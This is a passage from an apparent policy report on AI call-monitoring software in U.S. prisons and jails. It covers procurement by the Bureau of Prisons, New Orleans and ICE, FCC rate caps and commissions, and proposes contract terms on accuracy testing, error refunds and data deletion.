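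Other federal buyers have asked for much more evidence. The FBI, part of the same department as the Bureau of Prisons, invited companies to submit fingerprint, face and iris matching software for independent testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a notice about language services, NIST planned to require its own contractor to report precision, accuracy and *recall* (also called sensitivity). Although neither example involves prison calls, they show that a federal agency can make measured error rates a normal part of a purchase.

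The bureau may already be paying for translations that would help it test Verus. On December 19, 2025, four days after the deadline for replies, it justified a separate purchase of translation services in *LSJ Foreign Language Translation* (2025), warning that an interruption could endanger lives. According to Starbridge, the services include verbatim translation of prisoners' written and recorded communications. If people produce those translations, the bureau could run the same recordings through Verus and compare the results at little extra cost. A second translator would have to check a sample, because the human translations will contain mistakes too.

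The federal system could also expand to include voice matching. LEO launched Verus Voice AI two months after the award and offers it to existing customers, Correctional News reported. The contract announcement doesn't mention voice matching, and it is unclear whether the bureau could add it without another public notice.

### New Orleans and ICE

WRNO reported on August 25, 2026, that New Orleans Sheriff Michelle Woodfork had signed the contract with Bancroft Global earlier that month. No price, accuracy requirement or list of competing bidders appears to have been published. According to Paterson's *New Orleans sheriff wants to end federal jail oversight*, the jail holds 1,451 people, and court-appointed monitors report on conditions there under a federal consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to improve it. Woodfork wants to end the decree within her first year, which would remove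 one group of outsiders who might ask how the software performs.

To see more of what its agencies buy, the city requires them to make contracts, purchase orders and invoices available through a shared system. Hoodline (2026) reported that the ordinance followed a jailbreak that drew attention to the sheriff's spending. Some agencies have up to three years to join. The documents would show what the software costs, but they would include its error rate only if the contract required someone to measure it.

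Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is at an earlier stage, wants a system that can build voice profiles of tens of thousands of detainees from millions of archived calls. On October 27, 2026, it posted 133 answers to companies' questions and confirmed that they had until October 29 to reply, according to Manríquez. When one company asked how long the profiles would be kept, ICE answered that it had "not specified a retention period" at this stage.

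That answer is less alarming in a request for information than in a contract, because ICE can still set a limit. But the retention period affects what companies design and charge. If ICE chooses a system built to keep voice profiles indefinitely and sets a limit afterwards, deleting them may cost extra.

### Call charges, commissions and the rate caps

Families have long paid for most prison calls, and phone companies have often passed part of the money to the prison or jail as a *commission*. An older Texas prison contract, published by Prison Phone Justice, required the company to pay at least 40 percent of gross revenue. Under an earlier Securus contract in New Orleans, calls cost about 20 cents a minute and the sheriff's office received 86 percent of the revenue, or about $2.58 of the roughly $3.00 a family paid for a 15-minute call.

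A commission gives a sheriff a reason to choose the company that pays the jail most, even if another would charge families less. It can also hide the price of monitoring, because the county may never see a bill for the software if the company includes it in its phone service and recovers the cost from callers.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates these charges. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the FCC couldn't cap the price of calls within a state, and Congress gave it clearer authority in the Martha Wright-Reed Act of 2022. In July 2024, the FCC capped phone calls at 6 cents a minute in prisons and the largest jails, and at up to 12 cents in the smallest jails. It banned commissions and excluded most surveillance costs, including monitoring and voice matching, when it calculated the caps.

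That last decision mattered a great deal at Verus's price of 5 cents a minute. Monitoring every call would leave only one cent of a 6-cent charge for the phone service. A large jail that wanted this kind of monitoring would have had to pay for most of it from its own budget.

Phone companies, sheriffs and a group of states challenged the 2024 order in court, arguing among other things that the FCC had wrongly excluded security costs. Prisoners' advocates also challenged the order, and the cases went to the federal appeals court in Boston. Meanwhile, in June 2025, the FCC postponed the main deadlines to 2027. That October it adopted higher caps that included the surveillance costs it had excluded in 2024, and it allowed up to 2 cents a minute more for prisons' and jails' own expenses. The new caps were due to apply from April 2026.

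Sheriff John Montgomery of Baxter County, Arkansas, responded to the 2024 caps by shutting off his jail's phones on March 30, 2025 (Quandt, 2026, *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners*). The jail holds between 83 and 131 people a night and doesn't allow visits by children under seven. Ian Tice spent three months there before trial and had no contact with his two younger children. His wife, Mallory, said their three-year-old didn't understand where his father was.

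### Who should pay for surveillance

Sheriffs and vendors argue that a jail can't safely offer phone calls without security, so security is part of the cost of a call. If the rates don't cover it, a small county has to find the money elsewhere or restrict calls, as Baxter County did. Vendors add that software is much cheaper than staff. LeoTech credits Verus with improving investigations in Oklahoma's prisons without extra employees, and says it supports staff decisions rather than replacing them.

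For most jails, Verus is an additional expense, because staff never listened to every call. Listening to all of Suffolk's 600,000 minutes of calls a month would take 10,000 hours, the work of about 63 full-time officers. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, that would cost $300,000, compared with $30,000 for Verus at the Texas rate. But listening to 3.5 percent of the calls, the federal share in the 1990s, would take 350 hours and cost about $10,500. Verus may still be worth the expense if it finds enough that staff would miss.

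LeoTech also says the federal contract reflects "growing confidence" in products like its own. A sale shows only that a customer was persuaded. Without a published test, a second agency that relies on the first one's purchase learns very little about the product's accuracy.

Families object that they are paying to be monitored and often get poor phone service. The United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry and the National Consumer Law Center (2024) told the FCC about dropped calls, bad sound and, in California, crossed lines on which callers overheard strangers. At an FCC hearing in Chicago, Senator Tammy Duckworth described single conversations that had cost $50 to $70 because calls kept dropping and each new connection carried a fee. The FCC has since banned per-call fees.

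Bad phone lines probably make the monitoring worse too. Poor sound causes transcription errors, and a crossed line could put a stranger's words into the recording of a prisoner's call. Spending on better phones might improve the transcripts as well as the calls.

The families have the better argument about who should pay. Catching smugglers and preventing murders benefits the public, so there is a good case for public funding. Prisoners and their relatives benefit from suicide prevention, but they can't choose a cheaper service or decline the software. Public funding would also make officials compare monitoring with other uses of the money, such as counsellors. Cook County declined monitoring after making a similar comparison. A poor county might cut phone access to save money, so a change in funding would have to come with a guaranteed minimum of calls.

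### Contract terms that would change incentives

Some existing contracts and notices contain parts of what a better agreement would need, though mostly for other services.

| Term | Closest existing example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test | FBI biometric software, tested by NIST | Prison calls |
| Error reports by group | NIST's language contractor reports precision and recall | Separate figures for each group of speakers |
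| Limits on features | Alachua County removed voice identification | Limits on other AI tools |
| Approval of new AI | A Texas prison agency's requirement for computer services | Call monitoring |

The Texas requirement comes from *Cloud Services and IT Support under TDCJ Solicitation IW246648*, in which the state's prison agency required prior approval for any integration of AI. The same requirement in a phone contract would stop a company from adding AI monitoring by default. No public contract for call monitoring appears to make payment depend on measured accuracy, restrict the use of calls for training, or let an agency cancel because of a high error rate.

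The agency could withhold most of the first payment until the software passes an acceptance test on calls from the agency's own phones, in the dialects and languages its callers use. Small jails can't afford a full test, so a state purchasing office could run one before it puts a product on its list. Each jail could then make a few dozen planted calls to check for local problems such as noisy lines.

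A contract can make the vendor pay for reported errors. Suppose a jail records 60,000 ten-minute calls a month and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Staff would spend 100 hours reviewing about 600 false flags, which would cost the jail $4,000 at $40 an hour. The contract could allow 60 false flags a month and make the vendor refund the cost of reviewing the rest, about $3,600. That is 12 percent of a $30,000 monthly bill, enough for a vendor to notice.

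A refund for false flags alone would encourage the vendor to raise the threshold, which would cause the system to miss more suicide warnings, so the contract would also need to set a minimum sensitivity on planted calls. Because the jail would receive the refunds, it would have a reason to call real flags false. An independent reviewer should therefore judge a random sample of flags and report the results separately for each dialect and language.

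The contract should exempt auditors from any ban on third-party access, such as the one in Fort Bend, and let them publish error rates without the vendor's permission. The vendor could still keep its formulas secret.

After the Bronx Defenders complained about recorded calls, Securus at first checked only that office's numbers. A contract could require the vendor to tell the agency about an error within three days, and then to check for the same error at every other customer with the same setup. The vendor should also have to correct any reports it has sent to other agencies.

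At the end of a contract, the vendor should return or delete the recordings, transcripts and voiceprints, and prove that it has done so. Deletion is much harder once a company has trained a model on the calls, so any limits on training have to be in place beforehand. A complete ban could make transcripts less accurate, because training on similar audio can greatly reduce errors. One compromise would be to let the vendor train its speech recognition only on calls where every participant has agreed, and forbid it to use any calls to build products that predict crime.

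A right to cancel monitoring when it fails is of little use if cancelling also disconnects the phones. Monitoring should have its own price and end date, so that a jail can drop it and keep the phone service. The vendor would also give a refund for the months in which the software failed its test, replacing terms like LEO's no-refund policy.

When writing these clauses, counties can start from good ones in other counties' contracts. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, keeps a public library of prison and jail communications contracts. The United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry and the National Consumer Law Center have asked the FCC to endorse model contract language on call quality. That model language could also include a clause on accuracy.
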